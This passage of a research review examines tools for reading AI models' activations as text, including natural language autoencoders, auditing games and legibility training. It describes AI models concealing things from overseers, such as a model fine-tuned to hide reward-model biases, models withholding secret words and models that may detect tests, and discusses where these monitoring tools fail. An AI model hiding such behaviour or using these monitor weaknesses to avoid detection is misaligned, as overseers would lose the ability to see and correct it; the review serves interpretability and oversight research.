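The passage supported claims about its theme more often than claims about names, and claims about names more often than claims about exact details, such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the passage. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the fraction of variance explained about doubled.

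Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted one claim at a time and measured the effect on the error. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. The effects of individual deletions were noisy, so the reconstructor's error is a poor guide to whether any single claim is true.

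Repetition is a more practical clue. Across descriptions from the last ten tokens of a passage, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. The paper advises reading for themes and giving more weight to a specific claim if it recurs, but it tested this advice only on claims about the text. A mistake that the verbalizer learned from Claude's summaries could recur at every position.

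### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding the verbalizer for accurate descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the passage and four possible continuations, then scored its accuracy from 1 to 9. They weighted the score to make up about half the variation in the reward.

Applying this reward throughout training made false claims less common, but mainly by making the text vaguer. One passage announced an event held by a Korean language programme giving out Cornell gift cards. The standard autoencoder placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The one trained with the accuracy reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university. The second description is more accurate, but an investigator would learn very little from it.

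The scoring instructions were meant to prevent this. They gave the most credit for specific, correct details and almost none for vague statements, but they also penalized wrong details heavily. Suppose a correct name earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a vague phrase earns 0.1. Naming something then scores higher on average only if the verbalizer is right more than 55% of the time. Below that, the vague phrase is the better choice.

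Bazzani and Mossing got better results by adding the accuracy reward only for the last 50 steps, after 500 steps of ordinary training. Accuracy rose substantially, while vagueness increased only from 3.2 to 3.6 on their judge's scale. The text became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the model's activations, but other scores showed no meaningful decline.

The judge ignored claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state. This avoids rewarding the verbalizer for matching the judge's assumptions about the model, but the claims that matter most to an overseer get no supervision. With a limit of 150 tokens per description, this rule may even discourage such claims, since a verbalizer could use the space for checkable claims that earn points.

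### When more training stops helping

Bazzani and Mossing also measured how useful the text was for tasks that resemble auditing. They averaged the results over four versions of the method, with three runs of each. Every score improved a lot in the first 100 steps, then the scores diverged.

| Test | What the text has to reveal | After the first 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word that the model has learned to withhold | Improved for most of training |
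| Steering | A concept that researchers injected into the activations | Improved for most of training |
| Hint influence | Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Stayed flat |
| Author's age | The age group of a blog post's author | Stayed flat |
| Historical period | The era in which a book excerpt was written | Declined |
| Mathematics | A plausible method behind the model's answer | Declined |

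Reconstruction kept improving even as the last two scores fell. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the useful information was still in the activations but was displaced from the text by other information that reduced the error more. For the scores that stayed flat, they suspect the activations contain little more to find. Even Claude Opus 4.8 is much worse at inferring an author's age from the text than at inferring the historical period or the writer's native language.

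A fixed length forces details to compete for space in the text. Squared error weights each direction in the activation by its variance, but an overseer may care about something that barely affects the total. If the model's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for a tiny part of the variance, a phrase specifying the grammar of the next word could reduce the reconstructor's error more than one mentioning the suspicion.

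Copying the passage is another way to reconstruct an activation without explaining it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbatim quotation, although their length limit prevents copying a long passage in full. Bazzani and Mossing saw more quotation when they gave the verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive positions. This version's longest verbatim quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

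They then trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each passage, without a description. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the autoencoder. A description that just quotes the passage is legible and usually true, but it adds nothing for a reader who has the transcript. Their other test scores suggested that copying wasn't yet a serious problem.

Reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training. When ceselder released checkpoints from the independent run, they suggested that the one from step 300 was probably the most useful, although reconstruction kept improving for hundreds more steps. That was only a guess, but it fits the pattern Bazzani and Mossing measured.

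### Are vagueness and confabulation like blur and invented detail?

A codec built for low error blurs details it can't determine, while one built for realism invents them. Text seems to show a similar pattern, since the accuracy reward made it vague and ordinary training produces confident false details. The mathematics supports part of the comparison that follows, but the comparison is an inference that none of these experiments set out to test.

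Squared error does produce blur in a natural language autoencoder, but in the rebuilt activation instead of the text. The best reconstructor outputs the average of all the activations that could have led to the description:

$$AR^*(z) = \mathbb{E}[H\,|\,Z=z]$$

Suppose the verbalizer writes "Sarah" whenever the passage names a woman. The reconstructor learns to treat "Sarah" as "some woman" and outputs the corresponding average. The reconstruction error is the same as if the text had said "a woman", so the warm start and the KL penalty determine which wording the verbalizer uses.

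Both favour the specific wording. During the warm start, the verbalizer learns to match the distribution of Claude's summaries for each activation:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(q(s|h)\,\|\,AV_\phi(s|h)\big)\big]$$

Here q(s|h) is the distribution of summaries that go with activation h. A verbalizer that reaches the minimum samples its text from that distribution. This is posterior sampling, with the activation as the code and Claude's summary as the original. Claude had read the passage and could name the right woman. If the activation doesn't record the name, the verbalizer has to sample one, just as the two-bit codec produced a convincing digit that was usually wrong.

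If this account is right, false details should be common from the end of the warm start, and themes should be more accurate than names because activations record themes better. The penalty should also keep the verbalizer writing in the same specific style afterwards. The measurements by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fit these predictions, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that the verbalizer reads activations badly. Sampling many descriptions of one activation would be a better test, because names that the activation doesn't determine should change from one sample to the next.

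The accuracy reward scores the text itself, so it works like a distortion limit on what people read. The verbalizer responds by writing vaguer text, much as an image decoder under a distortion limit produces blurred pictures. Vague text is the better failure, because text can leave out what the writer doesn't know and still be true. "A woman" is true of both Alice and Sarah, whereas a grey pixel is wrong whether the original was black or white.

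The tradeoff between accuracy and fluency therefore need not be as sharp for text as for pictures, because a sentence can be natural, true and openly incomplete. But the KL penalty discourages such sentences if the reference model rarely produces them, and this reference model was trained on summaries from a model that had access to the answers. Summaries that left out whatever the activation was unlikely to contain might reduce confabulation without the loss of useful detail that Bazzani and Mossing saw. Writing them would require some independent knowledge of what activations contain.

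The decline in writing quality fits the comparison less well. The later descriptions are often crowded with fragments and repeated quotations, such as several versions of the passage's final phrase. They are neither smooth averages nor convincing inventions, and look more like the work of an encoder packing information into limited space in a form its decoder can use.

### The missing experiment

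None of these studies reports a sweep of the KL weight that measures both reconstruction and how well people understand the text. Bazzani and Mossing used a single weight, as did ceselder. The garbled early runs had no warm start, so they can't show what the KL penalty adds when there is a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the warm start and the penalty together are enough to keep the text readable, but it remains unclear whether the warm start alone would be enough.

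Image researchers can plot error against realism at a fixed number of bits and ask people to rate the results. An equivalent experiment for text would give every run the same warm start and vary only β, including a run with β at zero. It would compare runs at equal reconstruction and at equal training time, because a heavier penalty may simply slow training. It would also need people to use the text to answer questions about activations with known contents, since fluent text could score well on writing quality even if nothing in it were true.

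## What readers learn from the explanations

A natural language autoencoder's description usually lets a reader identify which conversation an activation came from, but it helps much less in deciding whether a specific statement about that conversation is true. Denamganaï measured both on the released autoencoders for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, by scoring what a reader could conclude from the text instead of how well the text rebuilt the activation.

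### Ranking a true account against false ones

The test used 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each conversation, Denamganaï took a single activation near the end of the chatbot's reply and had the verbalizer describe it. Separately, a language model read the conversation and wrote short accounts of its topic, its genre, what the user did and what the chatbot did.

The same model then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. For example, one false version changed the "reality-shifting adventure" the user was creating to a time-travelling one. Automatic filters kept a false version only if it read naturally, its new words appeared nowhere in the conversation, and a language model with access to the conversation chose the true account over it regardless of which was shown first.

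A reader gets some evidence, such as the description, and has to rank the true account above its rivals. The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting half, so guessing scores 0.5. But a reader can do better than 0.5 without useful evidence, because all the rivals are edits of one sentence and the unedited sentence may stand out. Denamganaï therefore repeated every test with evidence from a different conversation and reported the gain:

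$$\text{gain} = \frac{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{shuffled}}}{1 - S_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

Here S_own is the score with the right evidence and S_shuffled is the score with evidence from another conversation. The gain is zero if the evidence doesn't help and 100% if it allows a perfect ranking.

A language-model judge scored 0.615 with Qwen's descriptions of the right conversations and 0.563 with descriptions of other conversations. The difference is 12% of the gap between 0.563 and a perfect score of 1. The judge picks one candidate each time, so if each true account had eight rivals, these scores would mean that it picked the true one about 32% of the time with the right description and 22% with the wrong one.

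### The right conversation, the wrong details

In an easier version of the test, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, so the reader only had to identify the conversation. Nearly all the readers that saw only Qwen's description or activation gained between 58% and 74%. The table compares these results with those for telling true accounts from false ones, both in their original wording and after a language model had reworded the true account.

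| Evidence | Reader | Identification score | Gain on true or false, original wording | Gain on true or false, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Language-model judge | 0.97 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Transcript | Small entailment model | 0.77 | 62.9% | Not tested |
| Description | Language-model judge | 0.86 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Description | Small entailment model | 0.53 | 7.4%* | 2.6%* |
| Description | Qwen's reconstructor | 0.79 | 17.8% | 2.0%* |
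| Description | Gemma's reconstructor | 0.81 | 18.1% | 7.3%* |
| Activation | Qwen's reconstructor | 0.80 | 17.7% | 2.4%* |
| Activation | Linear probe | 0.86 | 17.3% | 4.9%* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The judge's near-perfect score on the transcript is partly due to the filters, which had already removed most rivals that a judge with the transcript would accept. The entailment model, a small network that estimates whether one text implies another, is a better check. It gained 63% from the transcript but no detectable amount from the descriptions, so the descriptions conveyed few of the details that were plain enough in the conversation.

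Rewording removed most of the gain for the reconstructors and the probe, which suggests they had been matching the descriptions' original wording more than their claims. Only the language-model judge kept a detectable gain from the reworded descriptions. It did about twice as well with Gemma's descriptions, gaining 26% in the original wording and 25% after rewording, but that is only about a quarter of what the transcript provides.

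This test doesn't show whether the verbalizer dropped the details or the activation never contained them. The linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the activations, predicts a numerical summary of the conversation. An exact summary would have given a gain of 81%, or 60% after rewording, so the probe recovered only a little of the detail. A single activation near the end of a reply may not record everything the user asked for at the beginning, or it may record it in a form that a general-purpose linear probe can't extract.

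Two other ways of turning activations into text did no better. The logit lens, which lists the words an activation would make most likely as the next output, gave the judge a gain of at most 7%. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, gave a gain of 19% on Gemma when Denamganaï asked it only to "Describe this text." It might have done better with specific questions, which its developers trained it to answer.

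### A reader from outside the pair

A private convention between the verbalizer and reconstructor could explain the low scores. To test this, Denamganaï used the reconstructors as readers. A reconstructor turns the description and each candidate account into activations, then ranks the accounts by how closely their activations match the description's in direction.

Gemma's reconstructor had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, yet it separated true accounts from false ones in Qwen's descriptions as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. With the descriptions in their original wording, the two reconstructors' gains differed by 0.3 percentage points, well within chance. Any conventions that Qwen's verbalizer and reconstructor share gave that reconstructor no advantage on this task.

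The result for Gemma was different. Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 points more from Gemma's descriptions than Qwen's reconstructor did, a sign that Gemma's describer and reconstructor share conventions that an outsider misses. After rewording, Gemma's reconstructor gained 18 points less than Qwen's, which Denamganaï can't explain. But Gemma's descriptions also helped the language-model judge most, so an outside reader can still learn something from a text that contains private conventions.

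This control, swapping one reconstructor for the other, wouldn't reveal misleading patterns that both autoencoders share. The same developers built both with the same basic recipe, so both could have learned such patterns from the summaries in their warm start.

### Whether a hint caused the answer

An overseer can simply read the transcript to answer any question that it contains enough information to answer. Denamganaï's other experiment uses multiple-choice questions with a hint added to the prompt. The reader has to work out whether the model chose its answer because of the hint, which is a fact about the model's own processing.

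In one example, the correct answer is A, but Qwen answers B without a hint. When the prompt says that a professor favours D, Qwen answers D, so the hint caused the answer. In a matching control, the professor favours B and Qwen answers B, as it would have anyway. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the answer it suggests, so readers need the run without a hint to tell which hint changed the answer.

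The reader has to choose between two accounts, that the hint drove the answer or that the answer was the model's own. The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, whereas the control hints usually pointed to the right one. A reader that knew the correct answers could therefore score 0.82 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, without knowing anything about the model. Denamganaï also scored the readers on cases in which every hint was wrong, where this shortcut does not work.

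No reader gained more than 8% from the descriptions, with or without the shortcut. The descriptions covered the question, its topic and the moment of answering, but none of the 465 for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

A linear probe trained for this task did find a difference in the activations. When given one answer caused by a hint and one that wasn't, the probe ranked them correctly 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma on MMLU. On the MMLU questions that Qwen got wrong without a hint, where knowing the answers can't help, the probe was correct 84% of the time, though with a wide margin of error.

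The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of this one distinction, while the verbalizer had to describe the activation without being given a question. Denamganaï also chose the position where the probe worked best on Qwen, and descriptions at other positions might mention the hint. The probe may be detecting something that only correlates with following a hint, such as uncertainty about the answer. Even so, the activation contained relevant information that the text left out. Bazzani and Mossing suspected that their own hint scores stopped improving because there was little more information to extract from the activations. The probe result is a reason to doubt that explanation, although it comes from different models.

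### Reconstruction from implausible claims

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstructing an activation from a text shows only that the text has enough information to identify the activation, much as a barcode identifies a product without describing it. The clearest demonstration is an experiment Denamganaï cites, in which another team warm-started an autoencoder on implausible claims.

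After training on Qwen2.5-7B's activations, that autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, and one that started from ordinary summaries explained 0.70. But a language model judged only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's.

Training for reconstruction raised the share of plausible claims only from 0.08% to 0.7% after the implausible start, but lowered it from 21% to 7.6% after the ordinary one.

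Denamganaï also describes WorkspaceBench, a 2026 benchmark by Blank, Bhatia and colleagues that tests whether descriptions reveal the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. For example, a model asked for the chemical symbol of the element with atomic number 26 should represent "iron" before answering "Fe". Blank and colleagues kept only cases where the model usually answered correctly without writing out its reasoning and neither the prompt nor the model's continuation named the intermediate step.

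The descriptions revealed much of this content, but nearly all also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. Blank and colleagues concluded that if the claims we can check are largely false, we should put little trust in the ones we can't. This rule is reasonable for a reader who has to accept or reject each claim. But Denamganaï points out that a description with several false claims can still help a reader choose between accounts if the claim they differ on is true.

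A language model that saw only the prompt also did well on WorkspaceBench, because Blank and colleagues had inferred many of the intermediate steps from the prompts. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it could make similar inferences. If it mentions iron, a reader can't tell from the word alone whether the activation represents iron or the verbalizer read something about atomic number 26 and worked out the rest.

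### Words that the prompt doesn't contain

Models trained to conceal a word provide better evidence that descriptions report what is in the activation. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used copies of four open models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They applied each original model's verbalizer to the fine-tuned copies without retraining the verbalizer.

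When the prompt was a request for the secret and contained none of the three words, the descriptions included the right word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. All three copies of a model received the same prompt and the verbalizer was the same, so the difference had to come from the activations.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation on the same text and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the 20 fine-tuned copies of each model, and the most informative positions came before the user's message. On a test for broader misbehaviour that a model had learned from narrow harmful training data, the method beat a baseline without access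 to the model's internals but did worse than the best specialised methods.

The forum post *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* describes a test in which the author added known concepts to a model's activations. The descriptions named all 24 correctly. When the added concept was only a minor part of the activation, the descriptions named it 46% of the time, and they never named it when the author left it out. This is only one person's test, but it has the right control, because the surrounding text was the same with and without the concept.

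These results show that the text can convey information that isn't in the prompt, but they come from favourable cases. Fine-tuning had trained each secret-word model to return to one concept throughout a conversation, and the forum experiment added a concept directly to the activation. An incidental detail from earlier in a conversation, like the ones in Denamganaï's rivals, may leave a much weaker trace.

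### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report successes that seem hard to reconcile with a 12% gain. They adapted an auditing game in which an investigator must find what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly common to reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it did.

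Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the investigator, with different tools in different runs. It won if its report established that the target knew its biases were a documented phenomenon. With access to the descriptions, the investigator could win without seeing any of the target's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical win, it got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the descriptions of the target's activations and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

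Descriptions also raised the win rate when the investigator could search all of the training data. They gave no benefit when it could search only the documents from the first stage of training, because it found the Oxford study there almost immediately. Descriptions mainly helped the investigator connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of individual biases it found.

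The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it already had the target's knowledge of the Oxford study. It could have mentioned reward-model bias from that knowledge rather than from the activation. The mention helps an investigator either way, because the knowledge came from the target's training, but it doesn't prove that the activation encoded the study when the target wrote the recipe. The target also always had the problem the investigator was looking for, so the win rate doesn't measure how often the investigator would report a problem in a model that had none.

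### Clues and verdicts

An investigator looking for a lead needs much less accuracy than a monitor that has to decide whether a single claim is true. Suppose the descriptions of a puzzling transcript suggest ten possible causes, one of which is right. An investigator who can test each cause in an hour will find the right one within ten hours, but a monitor that accepted all ten would be wrong nine times.

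Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked this way in one investigation, after an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language. These examples are strong evidence of a cause, and would be even if most of the other claims in the descriptions were false.

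Investigators can also read many descriptions, whereas Denamganaï gave each reader only one. At the lowest rate that Torrielli and colleagues found for secret words, the right word would appear about six times in 50 descriptions, and another copy's word once or twice at most. Counting the mentions would make the right word stand out. But a typical single description has at least a 75% chance of omitting it.

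Torrielli and colleagues also studied which positions an auditor should read, using 4.7 million descriptions and a language model that judged whether each one was about the threat under investigation. They counted a search as successful if it found a description about the threat, which is what an investigator needs to start. On three of their four datasets, reading 5% of positions achieved 95.8% of the success rate from reading all of them.

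Their remaining dataset contains attacks on models instructed to protect an access code. The judge counted 68% to 86% of descriptions as relevant. Some of these came from models that nobody had attacked and that were following their instructions. The descriptions correctly drew attention to the access code, but an auditor who took them as proof of an attack would have been wrong.

The same caution applies when descriptions suggest that a model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 descriptions per transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them mentioned an evaluation. If each description had even a 1% chance of mentioning one by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, this rule would flag 39% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The rule flagged only 4% of ordinary coding sessions, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on the number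 of descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure for comparisons and not as an estimate of what the model believes.

The comparisons came out as expected. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 where the model never voiced suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where this was tried. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but objects that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that recorded how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would change in the same way. A developer could still use the result as a reason to make the evaluation more realistic, since that decision doesn't depend on which of these states changed.

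A clue is useful only if the descriptions mention it and the investigator can test it. In the hint experiment, the descriptions would have given an investigator no reason to think about hints. Missing a lead hinders an investigation, but treating its absence as proof that nothing is wrong is a more serious mistake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* warns that regulators may make this mistake if they have heard that the method reveals a model's "true thoughts".

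### Language models in place of people

Most of the readers and judges in these studies are language models. In Denamganaï's main test, one model wrote the accounts, produced the rivals and did most of the filtering, and another stood in for the human monitor. Language models also judged whether claims were plausible in the implausible-start experiment, whether they were wrong in WorkspaceBench, and whether descriptions were relevant in the study by Torrielli and colleagues. In the auditing game, one Claude model investigated and another graded its reports. The secret-word results depend less on a judge's opinion, because a program can check whether a word appears.

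Model judges can be swayed by the order of the accounts and can approve false ones. When Denamganaï showed the filtering model two true accounts of the same conversation, it gave the first an average probability of 69%, and it chose the same account in both orders only 28% of the time. It also approved the time-travelling adventure as correct when it judged that account on its own. The filters therefore compare accounts in pairs and in both orders.

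Other checks suggest that the low scores aren't due to a poor monitor. When Denamganaï added a nonsense word to both the description and the true account, the monitor's score rose to 0.976, so it was using the text. A larger model from the same family as the one that wrote the accounts scored 0.605 on Qwen's descriptions, close to the original monitor's 0.615, so sharing a family gave it no advantage.

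Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report two human checks of automatic grading. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. They also graded 22 audit reports and adjusted the grader's instructions until its decisions matched theirs, so agreement on those reports is not an independent test of the grader. Both checks concern whether a model classifies text as a person would, not whether a person who reads a description forms true beliefs about the activation.

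People might do better than the model judges if they learned from experience to trust themes and ignore names and quotations, but they might also do worse. In the study by Levy and colleagues, people did barely better than chance at identifying which step of a model's written reasoning had influenced a later one. That reasoning was at least part of the process that produced the answer, whereas a verbalizer writes its description afterwards, from a single activation.

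## Training the model itself to be readable

If an activation doesn't hold a detail in readable form, a better verbalizer can't recover it. The alternative is to change the model, which usually makes it less accurate or increases the compute it needs. Researchers have tried this with activations, weights, written solutions and named concepts.

### Flipping one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* begins with a test of individual claims. A language model changes one specific claim in an explanation and leaves everything else alone, and the reconstructor then reads both versions. If z is the original explanation and z′ the edited one, the claim's grounding is

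$$\Delta = r(z) - r(z')$$

where r is the similarity between the rebuilt activation and the real one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers r by more than a set threshold.

A grounded claim can still be false. In one artificial story, Mia has a compass in a forest. The explanation placed her at a market with a mirror and scored 0.94. Changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, so the reconstructor was relying on both false words. Changing the true word "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. False but grounded claims appeared in all five standard runs on artificial stories. With an independent reconstructor, the share of these false claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, which suggests a private convention.

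The same test gave a different result on the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Its explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. This is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test misses claims at the same rate, the true figure would still be about 7.5%. The result also depends heavily on the quality of the edits, since one editing model often rewrote the surrounding text along with the claim, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold.

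Most of the missing details probably weren't in the activation in readable form. After correcting for guessing, simple probes recovered about 6% of specific facts, compared with 18% for the general topic. This fits Denamganaï's finding that descriptions identify a conversation much better than they convey its details.

Two obvious remedies failed. The first rewarded the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward rose, but the verbalizer had only rearranged its sentences, and an independent audit found no improvement. The second penalized the target model for the distance between its activations and their reconstructions. The model became no worse at predicting text, but its activations lost content that probes had been able to read. The penalty made the model less readable because the easiest way to reduce the distance is to discard whatever the reconstruction lacks.

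### A training loss for decodable content

The remedy that worked is called RECAP. It adds simple linear predictors that read the model's activations during training and have to recover chosen facts about the text. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}(h(\theta), y)$$

The first term is the ordinary language-modelling loss of a model with weights θ. The second is the predictors' error in recovering the known facts y from the activation h, such as whether each of 64 chosen words occurred recently. The weight w sets how much this error counts. After training, new probes test the activations, because the model and the original predictors might have developed an encoding that only those predictors can decode.

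In rate-distortion terms, the activation is the code, and its fixed width limits the rate. The language-modelling loss replaces distortion, and the third constraint is a supervised label.

Making a few facts readable raised the language-modelling loss only slightly. On artificial stories, the chosen content became fully decodable and the loss rose by 0.001 nats per token. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, making 64 words readable raised the loss by 0.010 nats, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. A rise of that size lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 1% on average. A newly trained probe ranked a present word above an absent one 97–99% of the time, compared with 77–80% without RECAP.

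With 512 words, the added prediction loss rose to 0.14–0.20 nats, or a 13–18% lower probability for the correct token. But the extra loss term was weighted ten times as heavily in this run, so the number of words doesn't account for the whole increase. At that heavier weight, a cruder version with 64 words added 0.064 nats.

Explanations also improved. On artificial stories, new verbalizers trained on the changed model reported the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private conventions disappeared. On Pythia, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%, and the share that were grounded rose from 48% to about 77%, so a third of the stated words were still grounded but false. A probe reading the same activations, set to find the same share of the words actually present as the verbalizer did, was correct on about 80% of the words it reported. RECAP therefore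 made the activation much more readable to a probe, but the verbalizer's text showed only part of that gain.

When training continued without the extra loss, most of the gain in decodability disappeared within 250 steps, but applying the loss at every tenth step preserved much of it. For words outside the chosen list, the probe did no better than on an ordinary model.

Decodable content may also have no effect on what the model does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports that replacing the activation barely changed Pythia's behaviour. An overseer who wants to know whether a model suspects it is being tested would need that suspicion to be labelled during training and to play a role in the model's decisions.

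### Models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code without using labels. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

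To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task with everything else held at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same language-modelling loss. Removing just the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

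The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head, a component that copies information between positions, finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause an error. The full model made that error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a small circuit alone, because the explanation predicted behaviour that nobody had used to find the circuit.

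Gao and colleagues plot a frontier between capability, measured by language-modelling loss, and interpretability, measured by circuit size. At a fixed total size, removing more weights gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Making the model wider moves the frontier outward, so a model can reach the same capability with smaller circuits. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights improves on both measures. It has fewer connections per neuron and more options for which ones to keep.

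But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed both problems in November 2026. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever be as capable as frontier models. They suggest using them to study particular behaviours of ordinary models, through trained "bridges" that translate between the two.

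The third constraint, a structural limit, is hard to separate from the rate. Specifying which of the N weights are nonzero takes roughly L log N bits, where L is the number of nonzero weights. Having fewer connections therefore shortens the description and leaves a person less to read.

But a small circuit isn't necessarily understandable. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

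### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

Written reasoning can also become less legible during training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People had more trouble judging whether the solutions were right, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

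Their alternative is a game between a prover that writes solutions and a much smaller verifier that estimates whether they are correct. The prover earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in one role and incorrect solutions in the other. The verifier trains on both kinds of solution, so it gets better at spotting mistakes over several rounds.

Kirchner and colleagues then showed 75 people a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and gave them 45 seconds to judge each one. They excluded four people whose judgements were no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and were correct much more often. This is the only study in this section that measured whether people judged individual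 outputs correctly.

The legible model solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

Here the code is the written solution, its capped length limits the rate, wrong answers are the distortion, and the third constraint is a reader's score. Optimising for a reader's approval can make an output look better without making it truer. Kirchner and colleagues guard against this by using known correct answers both to set the prover's reward and to train the verifier. When they rewarded the prover only for being convincing, people's accuracy didn't improve significantly, although that result comes from a pilot with 10 people and a flawed design.

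The size of the verifier also matters. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. The solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover, and they degenerated into repetition when it was 10,000 times smaller. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused these failures, but it makes sense that a capable verifier puts little pressure on the prover to write clearly.

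The experiment also suggests that a weak distance penalty doesn't keep a model's output legible when the reward favors illegible output. Every run included the same small KL penalty against the starting model, which had trained on human-written mathematics, yet the run rewarded only for correct answers became unintelligible. A heavier penalty might have prevented this.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) argue that the legibility tax arises from requiring the same text to be both correct and easy to check. They trained a solver for accuracy alone, froze it, and trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original prover-verifier game. They note that the original game might have done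 better if the prover could reason before writing its solution.

Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, so we don't know whether the tax has disappeared for human readers. Their method also gives up some information. They call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, which it did 99.8% of the time, but the solver may have reached that answer in a completely different way. This matters to an overseer who wants to know why the model gave its answer, though not to someone who only needs to check it.

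### Labelled concepts that carry other information

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from its input and uses only those predictions to choose an answer. A model that identifies birds might first score "black wings" and "medium-sized". The concept scores are the code, and their number and precision limit the rate. Wrong answers are the distortion, and the third constraint is that each score must match a supervised label for its concept.

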